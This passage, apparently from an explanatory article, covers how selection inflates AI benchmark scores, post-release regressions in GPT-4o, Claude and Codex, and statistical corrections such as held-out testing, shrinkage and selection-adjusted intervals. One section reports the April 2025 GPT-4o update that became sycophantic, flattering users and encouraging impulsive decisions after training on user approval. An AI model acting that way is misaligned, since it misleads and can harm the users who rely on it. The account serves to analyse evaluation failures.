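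The type of task may also matter. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines whether searches over training settings end with a choice that is actually worse than an earlier one. It finds no such loss in about 60 percent of searches, and cites theoretical work showing that reusing a test does less harm when the test has many possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a model is unlikely to guess the right one by chance.

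Benchmarks for new language models are often much smaller than ImageNet, and the leads on them are often small too. A 20-point gain on a 500-question benchmark should carry over to new questions about as well as the gains on ImageNet carried over to new images, unless leakage caused it. But the typical record-breaking lead on SWE-bench Verified is well under one standard error, while the 0.4-point lead at the top of ImageNet was about two standard errors on the original images.

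## Regressions found after release

The winner's curse makes a score too high, but it does nothing to the model, which will perform as well a month after launch as on launch day if nobody changes it. Selection therefore predicts a shortfall from the announced score that exists from the first day and stays about the same size. A decline during service means that something changed: the model, its settings, the software around it, or the work that people give it. (Chatbot Arena scores are an exception, because new votes gradually dilute a lucky start.)

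When a lucky score leads a developer to release a version that is actually worse than its predecessor, the loss is present from the day of release and is usually small.

Users would struggle to notice either problem. A customer would need about 3,600 tasks with a clear right or wrong outcome to measure a 1.5-point shortfall with a standard error of 0.75 points. Most regressions that made the news were too large, sudden or strange for selection to explain, and the small ones that selection does cause probably go unreported.

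### Behavior that no test measured

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update passed review.

OpenAI had tested several changes separately and then combined them. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. The combined model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly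 flagged sycophancy, and no test required for launch measured it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' unease.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The sycophancy was present from the first day, which is consistent with a selection effect, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the scores were high by chance. The users in the A/B test seem to have liked the model, and a second test with new users would probably have given the same result. OpenAI used similar feedback to train the model and to judge it, so a model that had learned to win approval would pass. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.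 The evaluation had a validity problem, which more users or questions would not have fixed.

The winner's curse may still have played a part, because OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial individually. If the company kept changes because they scored well, the sum of their measured gains was probably too high. But OpenAI suspects the changes did harm in combination, and it has not published the scores that would show how much of each gain was real.

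Gemini 2.5 Pro is a milder case. In June 2025, Google announced an update that it said addressed feedback on the previous release by improving the model's style and structure. Google also said in the announcement that the update was "maintaining its lead" on LMArena, a leaderboard of users' preferences. The earlier version had apparently topped the leaderboard even though some users disliked how it wrote, which is possible because a model can have a high average rating while many people are dissatisfied with it.

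### Faults in the service around the model

Between August and early September 2025, Claude users complained of worse answers, and Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run its models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's explanation:

- A routing error sent requests to the wrong servers. At its worst, in one hour on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
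- A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some output from Opus 4 and 4.1 between August 25 and 28, and from Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- A compiler bug interfered with how the chips select likely next tokens, and it affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The timing rules out selection as the explanation, because a lucky benchmark score cannot make a model get worse on a particular date. According to a status notice quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), one of the Sonnet 4 problems began on August 5 and its impact grew from August 29. Some users suspected that Anthropic was lowering quality to save money when demand was high. The company replied that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

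Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to a company statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025). Averaging also makes such faults harder to find. If a bug affects 16 percent of requests and makes those answers 10 points less accurate, the average falls by 1.6 points. That is less than one standard error on a 500-question benchmark, although the affected users may notice immediately. Anthropic was still identifying affected models on September 12, when it found that one of the bugs had also affected Opus 3, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

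The next round of complaints, in spring 2026, concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes, all of them changes to the product:

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
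| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Before making the first change, Anthropic had found in tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. It considered the trade worthwhile until users disagreed. The second change was meant to speed up sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once but instead did so on every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it was doing what it was doing. Code reviews, automated tests and staff use all missed the bug, partly because it occurred only in sessions that had gone idle and partly because two unrelated experiments hid it.

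The third change is the most relevant to benchmark noise. Anthropic had told Claude to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Anthropic found no loss in weeks of testing. After the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

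A loss of that size is easy to miss. If it means 3 points on a test where the model scores around 70 percent, a developer would need about 930 questions, with one answer each, for the loss to reach two standard errors under Wang's rule. The figure may be too large, because Anthropic found it by looking through many results for a bad one. The drop appeared for two models, which makes a real loss more likely, but its size is uncertain.

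Anthropic shipped this instruction on the same day as Opus 4.7, so people who used the new model in Claude Code got less than its full performance from the first day. Selection predicts the same pattern, but here the cause was a prompt. The timing of a regression can therefore rule out selection as the cause, but isn't enough to establish it.

Developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models were not to blame. Some users had felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Anthropic denied that it had not been fully open and told Fortune (2026) that the issues had specific technical causes, which it had fully documented and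 fixed.

The strongest evidence from users was an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not verify all of her claims, but that the symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic identified. Other suspicions remain unconfirmed, including one user's report that the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

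OpenAI's investigation of its own coding agent, Codex, had a less definite outcome. In October 2025, the Codex team reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) that it had found no large problem that would explain a steady decline. The team blamed a mixture of smaller faults and changes in behavior over time, some of which new features had encouraged. But the investigation missed at least one fault, which a user, johnzfitch, traced in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to a security measure that ran each time Codex started. The first affected version had come out on October 1, a month before the team's report. The user reported the cause on January 8, 2026, with benchmarks and steps to reproduce it, and OpenAI had a fix the next day. This fault does not explain all the complaints, but it shows that a developer can search hard for a real problem and not find it.

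### Complaints without a confirmed cause

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Less than two weeks later, 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a post from a Chinese technology outlet, reported that early praise had given way to complaints that the model had become less intelligent. Chinese-language users seemed to be the worst affected, and many believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. The post blames a shortage of computing power but offers no evidence. It reports that some users said a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex software, released on September 15, helped somewhat. It does not quote OpenAI on the cause or on whether there was a fault.

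The post recommends a web page that tries to identify which GPT model is answering. The page relies on differences between models in the patterns of the supposedly random numbers they generate. If the method works, it could detect a request that went to the wrong model, but not a fault that left the right model in place, such as a lower effort setting.

快科技 also remarks that complaints of this kind follow nearly every major release. Capacity shortages at launch could explain that, but so could the way people decide to adopt a model. Suppose 1,000 people try a new version on a difficult task that it solves half the time. The 500 who see it succeed start using it. On their next task of the same difficulty, 250 of them see it fail. Among these users the success rate has fallen from 100 to 50 percent, although the model has not changed. Here the winner's curse affects users' first impressions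 instead of the developer's benchmark. Complaints of decline can also be correct, as in the Claude Code case, so logs or repeated tests are needed to tell whether the model has become worse.

A complaint about a model may also concern a different version from the one the developer tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card dated August 6, describes an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ChatGPT users, with a slider that controls how much effort the model puts into a response. People who used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex or ChatGPT Work still got the July version. Two customers could therefore disagree about whether Sol had got worse and both be right, because they were using different versions or, within ChatGPT, different effort settings. To compare a complaint with an announced score, a reader needs to know the product, the date and the effort setting as well as the model's name.

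### Why a better average can feel worse

Many regressions occur even when nothing has gone wrong. If 10 percent of questions turn from wrong to right and 8 percent turn from right to wrong, the score rises by 2 points. But if the old version scored 70 percent, the new one fails about one in nine of the questions the old one got right. Users are likely to notice those failures because they had built their work around what the old version could do. They may take longer to discover the new successes because they had stopped asking for what the old version got wrong.

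Reversals on this scale are common among small open models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using one deterministic answer per question. The next table covers 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. The percentages of questions that changed are calculated from the paper's counts of lost answers and its changes in score.

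| Update | Change in score, in points | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Share of old right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 8.6% | 9.2% | 29% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 9.6% | 7.8% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 14.3% | 12.2% | 29% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 17.3% | 9.1% | 27% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 21.4% | 7.2% | 25% |

The share of previously correct answers that a new version gets wrong barely depends on how much its score improved. Gemma 2 scored 14 points higher than its predecessor but still failed a quarter of the questions the older model had answered correctly.

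Guessing accounts for some of these regressions. Qwen 2.5 answered 1,245 questions correctly. If it guessed at random among ten options whenever it did not know the answer, about 200 of those correct answers would have been lucky guesses, and a new model would miss most of them without being worse at anything. On GSM8K, where a model must produce a number and guessing rarely works, Qwen 3 missed only 31 of the 1,196 questions that Qwen 2.5 answered correctly. But the newer Mistral model missed 24 percent of the questions its predecessor answered correctly on the same test, even though its score rose by almost 13 points.

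Asking each question several times helps to separate lasting changes from chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points. Cacioli classed 15.3 percent of the questions as reliably better and 12.7 percent as reliably worse. A change of two correct answers in ten could be enough to count, so some of these changes must be noise. But the median change among the affected questions was nine answers in ten, which chance variation between tries is very unlikely to produce.

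The paper also reports that Qwen got worse on 254 questions, no more than randomly swapping the two versions' labels could produce. Random swapping on the 560 changed questions would put about 280 in each direction and rarely more than 299, the limit Cacioli reports. The result therefore seems to show only that losses did not outnumber gains, as expected when the score went up, and not that the losses were noise. The paper's figures for the Llama pair are harder to use because they disagree. The share of questions on which Llama got worse is 10.3 percent in one place and works out at 13.5 percent in another.

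A single try per question doesn't reliably show which answers have changed. For the Llama models, Cacioli found that a quarter of the apparent changes based on one deterministic answer were not reliable changes over ten tries. The single-answer comparison also missed 42 percent of the reliable changes. Sheng and Lu's counts probably contain both kinds of error, so they are better evidence that reversals are common than of their exact frequency.

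Losses can also concentrate in one subject. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 improved in economics, psychology and physics but got worse in law. A law firm that upgraded to Qwen 3 because of its higher average could have chosen a less accurate model for its own work.

Commercial models have also regressed on tasks that rarely appear in announcements. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how closely models' essay marks agreed with those of human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose by 0.03 to 0.06 from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 0.09 to 0.13 from 4.5 to 4.6. All five version updates in the study also changed how harshly the models graded, so a school that kept the same prompt and passing mark would have passed different students after an update.

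None of these reversals is evidence of the winner's curse. Any two models that differ will each get some questions right that the other gets wrong, however the developer chose them. But developers who choose by average score can't see how many answers got worse. A candidate that corrects 3 percent of answers and breaks 1 percent gets the same score as one that corrects 10 percent and breaks 8 percent, and the second will annoy far more existing customers. These losses are also hard to predict. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old model, and accuracy clearly improved in only one of the three cases they tested.

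### Scores that moved on launch day

The announcement of GPT-6 Astra is more relevant to selection than any of the complaints. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page from the first hours after publication. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Astra's score stayed at 97.6 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8 to 78 and then to 83, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 83 to 80.5 and back. Each score matches a whole number of problems out of 41, so Fable's ten-point drop probably reflects a difference of four problems.

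Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back to 4.2 percent, and its coding score rose from 57.7 to 57.9. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint, the surrounding software and the run. It said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimates of the performance available to users.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. The changes are weak evidence that OpenAI did this. Some favored competitors, such as higher scores for two Claude models on a health benchmark, and OpenAI later reversed others that had favored Astra.

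According to a note on the page, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." If four effort settings were equally good and each score had independent noise of 1.5 points, the highest would be about 1.5 points too high on average. More effort usually improves a model, so luck probably adds less than that. The gap between the best setting and the one a customer normally uses is likely to be larger. That gap is a real difference in performance that exists from the first day, so a retest at the best setting would not reveal it.

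Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, can depend heavily on the setup. OpenAI reported 99.99 percent for Astra. The benchmark's creators measured 99.9 percent with an especially powerful set of tools and 63 percent with their standard tools. The first of these results confirms OpenAI's score under nearly the same conditions and leaves almost no room for inflation. But a customer with ordinary software could see a score 37 points lower, a gap many times larger than any plausible winner's curse.

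### How to isolate selection

The cases described here therefore provide almost no direct evidence of selection bias. They are not evidence against it either, because complaints and incident reports are a poor way to find an error of one or two points. Finding it takes a retest of the released version on launch day, before the service has had time to change. What a lower score would mean depends on what the tester keeps the same:

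| Retest of the released version | Possible causes of a lower score |
|---|---|
| Launch day, same questions, same settings, new answers | Lucky answers in the original test, or a difference between the tested model and the served one |
| Launch day, same questions, the product's default settings | Also a lower effort setting, weaker tools or a different prompt |
| Launch day, new questions of the same kind, original settings | Lucky answers or questions, leakage, or harder new questions |
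| A month later, same questions and settings as on launch day | A change in the model or the service |

The retest on new questions comes closest to measuring score inflation, but the new questions can be harder, as the earlier retests of image classifiers showed. Testing the old version on them too helps correct for that. Retesting the rejected candidates would help distinguish selection from leakage, because leakage also inflates their scores.

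One release would rarely be enough to detect the bias. In the earlier example of eight candidates, the winner's score was 1.8 points too high, but the difference between two scores on separate sets of 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.9 points. A researcher would have to average over roughly ten such releases before a bias of that size reached two standard errors. Larger tests would reduce the number of releases needed.

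Developers may already have some of the data. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says its comparison scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from the scores in earlier cards. If models tend to score lower in the next model's card than in their own, lucky answers may have raised the original scores. But OpenAI also says it continually changes its models, so a newer snapshot may not be the model it first announced. The comparison would be much more useful if OpenAI kept an unchanged copy of each released version and retested it with the original settings.

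## Ways to correct a score after selection

A developer can correct a winning score before announcing it. In the earlier example, eight candidates have a real spread of 1 point, and each score has its own noise of 1.5 points on a 500-question selection set. Suppose the candidates score 72.6, 71.6, 70.8, 70.2, 69.8, 69.2, 68.4 and 67.4 percent, and the old version's true performance is 70 percent. The eight scores average 70.0, so the winner leads the average by 2.6 points. On average, only 0.8 points of such a lead are real, so a good correction should return a score near 70.8.

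The right correction depends on what the score is used for. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares methods for A/B tests of several versions of a product and distinguishes two errors. The winning score is 1.8 points above the winner's true performance, but only about 1.2 points above the true performance of the best candidate, which is not always the winner. The 0.6-point difference is the *regret*, the performance the developer loses by sometimes picking the wrong candidate. Customers need a correction for the first error because they get the winner.

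In the simulations, none of the corrections was best for every purpose. Picking the highest uncorrected score gave the lowest regret, so a developer can keep choosing that way and correct only the score it reports.

### Scoring the winner on new questions

The simplest correction is to choose a candidate on one set of questions and report its score on another. The winner's luck on the first set does not carry over to the second, so the winner would score 70.8 percent on average on 500 held-out questions. The method requires no assumptions about how much the candidates differ. It also needs fewer answers than the selection, 1,000 compared with 4,000, because only the winner and the old version are tested on the second set.

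The drawback is that the held-out score is noisy. Its standard error is 2.0 points, and by Wang's rule the paired gain over the old version has the same standard error. A real gain of 0.8 points would reach two standard errors only with about 13,000 held-out questions.

If the developer has no new questions, it must divide the 500 it has. Choosing the winner on 250 of them lowers its real lead from 0.8 points to 0.6, and reporting its score on the other 250 raises the standard error to 2.9 points. The uncorrected score has a root-mean-square error (bias and random error combined) of about 2.5 points, so a held-out set of fewer than about 330 questions gives a less accurate score, on average, than the uncorrected one. The held-out score may still be worth having, because random errors tend to cancel over a series of releases, while selection pushes every score upward.

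Hu and Tang measured this trade-off in their prompt-rewriting experiments. They compared each run's reported gain with the result of an *audit*, which scored only the starting and current instructions on questions not used in selection. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated gain, in points, for three sizes of selection set. It also includes shrinkage, a correction that needs no new answers.

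| Estimate of the gain | Extra answers | 16 selection questions | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run's own report | 0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Shrinkage | 0 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Audit on 16 questions | 32 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Audit on 32 questions | 64 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Audit on 64 questions | 128 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 questions | 256 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

With 16 selection questions, the reported gains were 10.8 points too high on average. An audit on 64 questions removed that bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, using a tenth as many answers as the selection. But the remaining error was almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, so a single audited gain was still very uncertain. With 256 selection questions, the reported gains were only 1.8 points too high, and the 64-question audit made the estimate worse because it added more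 noise than the bias it removed.

A held-out set also stops being held out if the developer uses it to choose which version to release. If two finalists are equally good and the developer scores both on the 500 held-out questions, reporting the higher score would bring back about 0.8 points of inflation.

In *cross-fitting*, the developer chooses a candidate on one half of the questions and scores it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. Every question contributes to the reported score, which helps when questions are limited, but the developer may choose a different candidate on each half. In the example, cross-fitting on the original 500 questions would give 70.6 on average, slightly below the winner's 70.8, because a choice based on 250 questions is worse than one based on 500. Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting removed bias best when the options were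 similar, as candidates for one release usually are, and that leaving the score uncorrected was better when the options differed greatly.

### Shrinking the lead

Shrinkage moves the winner's score toward the average of the candidates. The reliability in the example is 31 percent, so the developer keeps 31 percent of the winner's 2.6-point lead over that average, or 0.8 points, and reports 70.8. The method requires the scores of all the candidates and an estimate of how much the candidates really differ.

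Tweedie's formula, which the statistician Bradley Efron proposed as a remedy for selection bias in 2011, gives the same answer by another route:

corrected score = measured score + noise variance × slope of the log density of measured scores

The density describes how common each score is among candidates. Above the average, higher scores are rarer, so the slope is negative and the correction lowers the score. If measured scores follow a bell curve with a variance of 3.25 (1 from real differences and 2.25 from noise), the slope at 72.6 is −2.6/3.25, or −0.8. Multiplying by the noise variance of 2.25 gives −1.8, so the corrected score is again 70.8.

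The formula is useful because it depends directly only on the distribution of measured scores, which a researcher can observe, unlike the distribution of true performance. With thousands of measurements, as in genetics, a researcher can estimate the slope well. Eight candidates are far too few, so the developer has to assume a shape for the distribution.

That assumption is a *prior*, a belief about how much candidates differ before any test. If the prior is right, the corrected score needs no further adjustment for selection. The correction keeps the same share of the winner's lead whether there were eight candidates or a hundred, although the lead will usually be larger with a hundred. If the developer wrongly believes that the real spread is 2 points, it keeps 64 percent of the lead and reports 71.7, which leaves about half of the original error.

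The candidates' own scores provide only a rough check on the prior. The eight scores have a variance of 2.86. Subtracting the noise variance leaves 0.61 for real differences, which implies a reliability of 21 percent, compared with the true 31 percent. A 95 percent interval for the reliability, based on these eight scores alone, runs from 0 to about 81 percent.

Shrinkage worked well for single choices in Hu and Tang's experiments. With 16 questions, the winners' measured leads were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage brought them within 0.6 points of the held-out result. Over whole runs, it removed nearly all of the average bias but left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in particular settings. It overcorrected on TREC, where the early improvements were large and real. On the other two tasks it undercorrected, because a lucky score for the current version affects the measured gains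 of all its challengers, and shrinking those gains toward their average cannot remove this shared error. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on designing experiments with many options, describes shrinkage methods, such as Efron's, as partial corrections.

A cruder method subtracts the amount that luck would add if the candidates were equally good. For eight candidates, that is 1.42 × 1.5, or 2.1 points, which gives a corrected score of 70.5. A developer that ignored the shared noise would use the full standard error of 2.0 points, subtract 2.9, and report 69.7, which is below the average candidate's score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* compares six ways of reporting the best prompt's score, including cross-fitting and a bootstrap. Subtracting an amount based on the effective number of candidates matched or beat the other five on mean squared error.

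### Intervals for a winner

A corrected score still needs an error bar. The ordinary 95 percent interval for a score of 72.6 on 500 questions runs from 68.6 to 76.6, but it is valid only if the developer chose the model in advance.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) developed intervals that account for the fact that the candidate won. In the example, half of the noise is shared, so if the winner had scored lower, the runner-up's score would have fallen by about half as much. The two would have tied at 70.6, and below that the winner would have lost. The method therefore treats the winner's score of 72.6 as a draw from a bell curve cut off below 70.6, and works out which values of true performance could plausibly have produced it. The resulting interval is 64.4 to 76.6.

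The method also returns a single estimate, here 71.9. This estimate is *median-unbiased*, meaning it is equally likely to be too high or too low, as MIT's *How to avoid a “winner’s curse” for social programs* explains. It is higher than the 70.8 from shrinkage because the winner leads the runner-up by a clear five questions and the method uses no prior belief that the candidates are alike.

This method can give very wide intervals and low estimates when the top two scores are nearly tied. If the runner-up had scored 72.4, one question behind, the interval would run from about 34 to 75.6 percent, and the median-unbiased estimate would be 65.6, lower than any candidate's score. A good model with ordinary luck could win narrowly, but a much worse model would also win narrowly on the rare occasions when it won. With the other scores fixed, the method cannot rule out the worse model. *A Flexible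 Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) cites a proof that such intervals have infinite length on average.

Andrews and colleagues' *hybrid* method limits the problem. It first builds an interval around each candidate's score, wide enough that all the intervals are likely to contain the true scores at once, and then restricts the conditional calculation to the winner's interval. If the first step uses a tenth of the 5 percent error allowance, the lower end in the example cannot fall below about 65.6, however close the runner-up is. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the hybrid intervals were wider than they needed to be.

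Zrnic and Fithian's own method, the *zoom correction*, starts from an older idea. To make eight intervals right at once, a statistician can divide the 5 percent allowance by eight and widen each interval accordingly. The winner's interval is then valid too, whichever candidate wins. In the example, this widens the margin from 1.96 to 2.73 standard errors, and the interval runs from 67.0 to 78.2. The zoom correction saves width by spending almost none of the allowance on candidates that had no real chance of winning:

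1. For each possible set of true performances, define a range of plausible scores for every candidate. Candidates far below the best get very wide ranges, which use up little of the allowance, and the contenders share the rest.
2. Keep every set of true performances whose ranges contain all the scores that the candidates actually got.
3. Report the lowest and highest true performance of the winner among the sets that remain.

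The eight candidates are too close together for this to help, so the zoom interval is also 67.0 to 78.2. But suppose the developer had also tried 92 configurations that scored around 30 percent. Dividing the allowance by 100 would widen the margin from 5.6 points to 7.1, while the zoom correction would leave it at about 5.6.

The zoom interval can extend further below the winner's score than above it. If the winner had scored 72.6 and all seven rivals 55, the interval would run from about 67.0 to 76.7 (treating the standard errors as equal). The upper end is almost the same as for an ordinary interval, because rivals at 55 would have had little chance of beating a model whose true performance was 77. They would have had a better chance against one at 67, so the lower end keeps the full correction. As the winner's lead grows further, the lower end also approaches that of the ordinary interval.

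| Method | Interval if the runner-up scored 71.6 | Interval if it scored 72.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ignoring selection | 68.6–76.6 | 68.6–76.6 |
| Conditional on winning | 64.4–76.6 | 34–75.6 |
| Zoom correction | 67.0–78.2 | 67.0–78.2 |

The zoom correction requires only the scores and a limit on their errors, so it works even when the amount of noise the candidates share is unknown. However, it does not correct the score itself. The interval in the example is still centered on 72.6, and a reader who uses that as the best estimate repeats the mistake of taking the selected score at face value. All of these intervals include 70, so none shows that the new version is better than the old one.

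### Repeating the split

Zhang and colleagues designed a method called SIREN for developers who tune prompts or other settings. After the tuning ends, SIREN takes a fixed shortlist of candidates and a fresh pool of questions:

1. Split the pool at random into two halves.
2. Score every candidate on one half, and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
3. Score the candidates on the other half, and average those scores using the weights.
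4. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

SIREN computes an interval by randomly changing how much each question counts 2,000 times and recalculating the approximate effect on the result each time. The interval accounts for a question's influence on both the choice and the final score.

Weighting the candidates instead of picking one winner avoids a sudden jump when two are nearly tied. In simulations, intervals based on a single winner contained the true value as little as 89.8 percent of the time near ties, instead of the intended 95 percent. With weights, the figure stayed between 93.7 and 96.0 percent.

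However, the weights also change what SIREN estimates. In the main experiments, a candidate's weight is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score, with scores between 0 and 1. In the eight-candidate example, the winner would get 12.8 percent of the weight, barely more than an equal share of 12.5 percent. SIREN would therefore return about 70.0, the average of the whole shortlist, rather than the winner's 70.8. Lowering a setting called the temperature from 1 to 0.01 would raise the winner's weight to 57 percent, but would also bring back some of the sensitivity to ties.

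In the paper's main results, on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, the highest score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimates were within 0.2 points of it. But the reference is the expected result of SIREN's own weighting rule, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps can include differences between reporting rules as well as errors. Much of the 1.0 to 3.1 points is probably the real advantage of good prompts over average ones. When they picked a single winner on half of the questions, scored it on the other half and averaged over ten splits, the results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the highest score. This gap is a better guide to the inflation, though probably slightly too high, because choosing on half of the questions gives worse choices.

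SIREN works best for comparing ways of tuning a model. A developer releasing a particular model needs an estimate for that model, which a plain held-out score provides.

### Adding up the gains of many releases

A series of model releases closely resembles the way internet companies improve their products. They run many A/B tests, launch the changes that do well, and add up the measured effects to estimate how much the product has improved. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied the bias in that total, which grows with every launch because only changes that tested well are included.

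If a change has a true effect *a* and a standard error σ, and the company launches it when its measured effect exceeds a threshold *c*, it adds this much to the expected overstatement of the total:

σ × φ((c − a)/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, which is 0.40 at its center. Suppose a developer tests ten new versions, each exactly as good as the old one, with a standard error of 2 points, and releases every version that scores higher than the old one. Each test adds an average of 2 × 0.40, or 0.8 points, to the total announced gain. On average, the developer releases five versions and announces gains that total 8 points, though the real gains are zero. This assumes the developer measures the old version again for each comparison, since otherwise much of the error cancels from one announcement to the next.

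Lee and Shen's correction adds up the same expression over all the tests, including those that did not lead to a launch, and subtracts the result from the announced total. It uses measured effects because the true effects are unknown, and it is imperfect because measured effects are more spread out than true ones. In the example, the correction would remove 5.6 of the 8 false points on average. If the developer released only versions that were ahead by at least 1.96 standard errors, the overstatement would be 1.2 points, and the correction would remove 2.2.

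Shrinkage is the main alternative. Responding to a reader's doubts about a correction used at Airbnb, the statistician Andrew Gelman recommended a multilevel model, which estimates all the effects together and shrinks each one toward the others (*Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*). *Overcoming the winner's curse*, a paper from Amazon, proves that if the company's prior is correct, shrinkage removes the bias from the estimated total effect of launched features and gives intervals with the right coverage. Large internet companies can estimate the prior from many past tests. A model developer has few releases to learn from, but it may have scored hundreds of internal candidates, and those scores would help if it kept them.

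### When new questions do not help

Testing on new questions removes the luck from a score, but it doesn't correct a fault in how the developer measures performance. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how serious such a fault can be in research that uses past data to make decisions, such as which patients should get which treatment. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision, so researchers often train a statistical model to predict it. They then choose the decisions with the best predictions and also use predictions to estimate the benefit. Of 55 papers in one journal that reported such benefits, 53 relied on this approach.

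Some of those papers split the data, training one model to choose and another to evaluate. Bastani and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated program that assigns refugees to cities to help more of them find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one, but the standard method still showed gains of around 60 percent. Models trained on separate data can still make the same errors. If both models overestimate a city's benefits for the same kind of refugee, the first will assign those refugees there and the second will overestimate the gain.

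The objection does not apply to an ordinary held-out benchmark score. Bastani and colleagues exempt simple averages over a fixed number of options because those averages are unbiased. A benchmark score is an average of graded answers, and the developer can test any candidate on any question, so the developer doesn't need to predict how a candidate would have scored.

New questions alone don't correct a score when a prediction or an unreliable grader replaces the measurement. Ai2, for example, searched for the best data mixture for Olmo 3 using equations that predict scores from the mixture. The best predicted score would probably be too high, and new questions would not fix the equations, but Ai2 avoided the problem in its final results by testing the trained models. Benchmarks with an AI judge are more exposed. If the judge favors long answers, selection will favor candidates that write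 them, and the same judge will score them too high again on the held-out questions. If 1 point of the winner's lead in the example came from this preference, it would remain even with a perfectly clean split, and only a different judge or human graders could reveal the error.

### What outsiders need to know

An announcement usually gives only the winning score, the old version's score and perhaps the number of questions. A reader can test both versions on new questions, or on a benchmark that came out after the release and so cannot have influenced the choice. Without a retest, the correction depends heavily on the number of candidates, as the next table shows for the same example.

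| Candidates | Winning score | Expected overstatement | Corrected score | Gain over the old version's 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6 | 0 | 72.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 72.6 | 0.7 | 71.9 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 72.6 | 1.8 | 70.8 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 72.6 | 2.2 | 70.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 72.6 | 3.1 | 69.5 | −0.5 |

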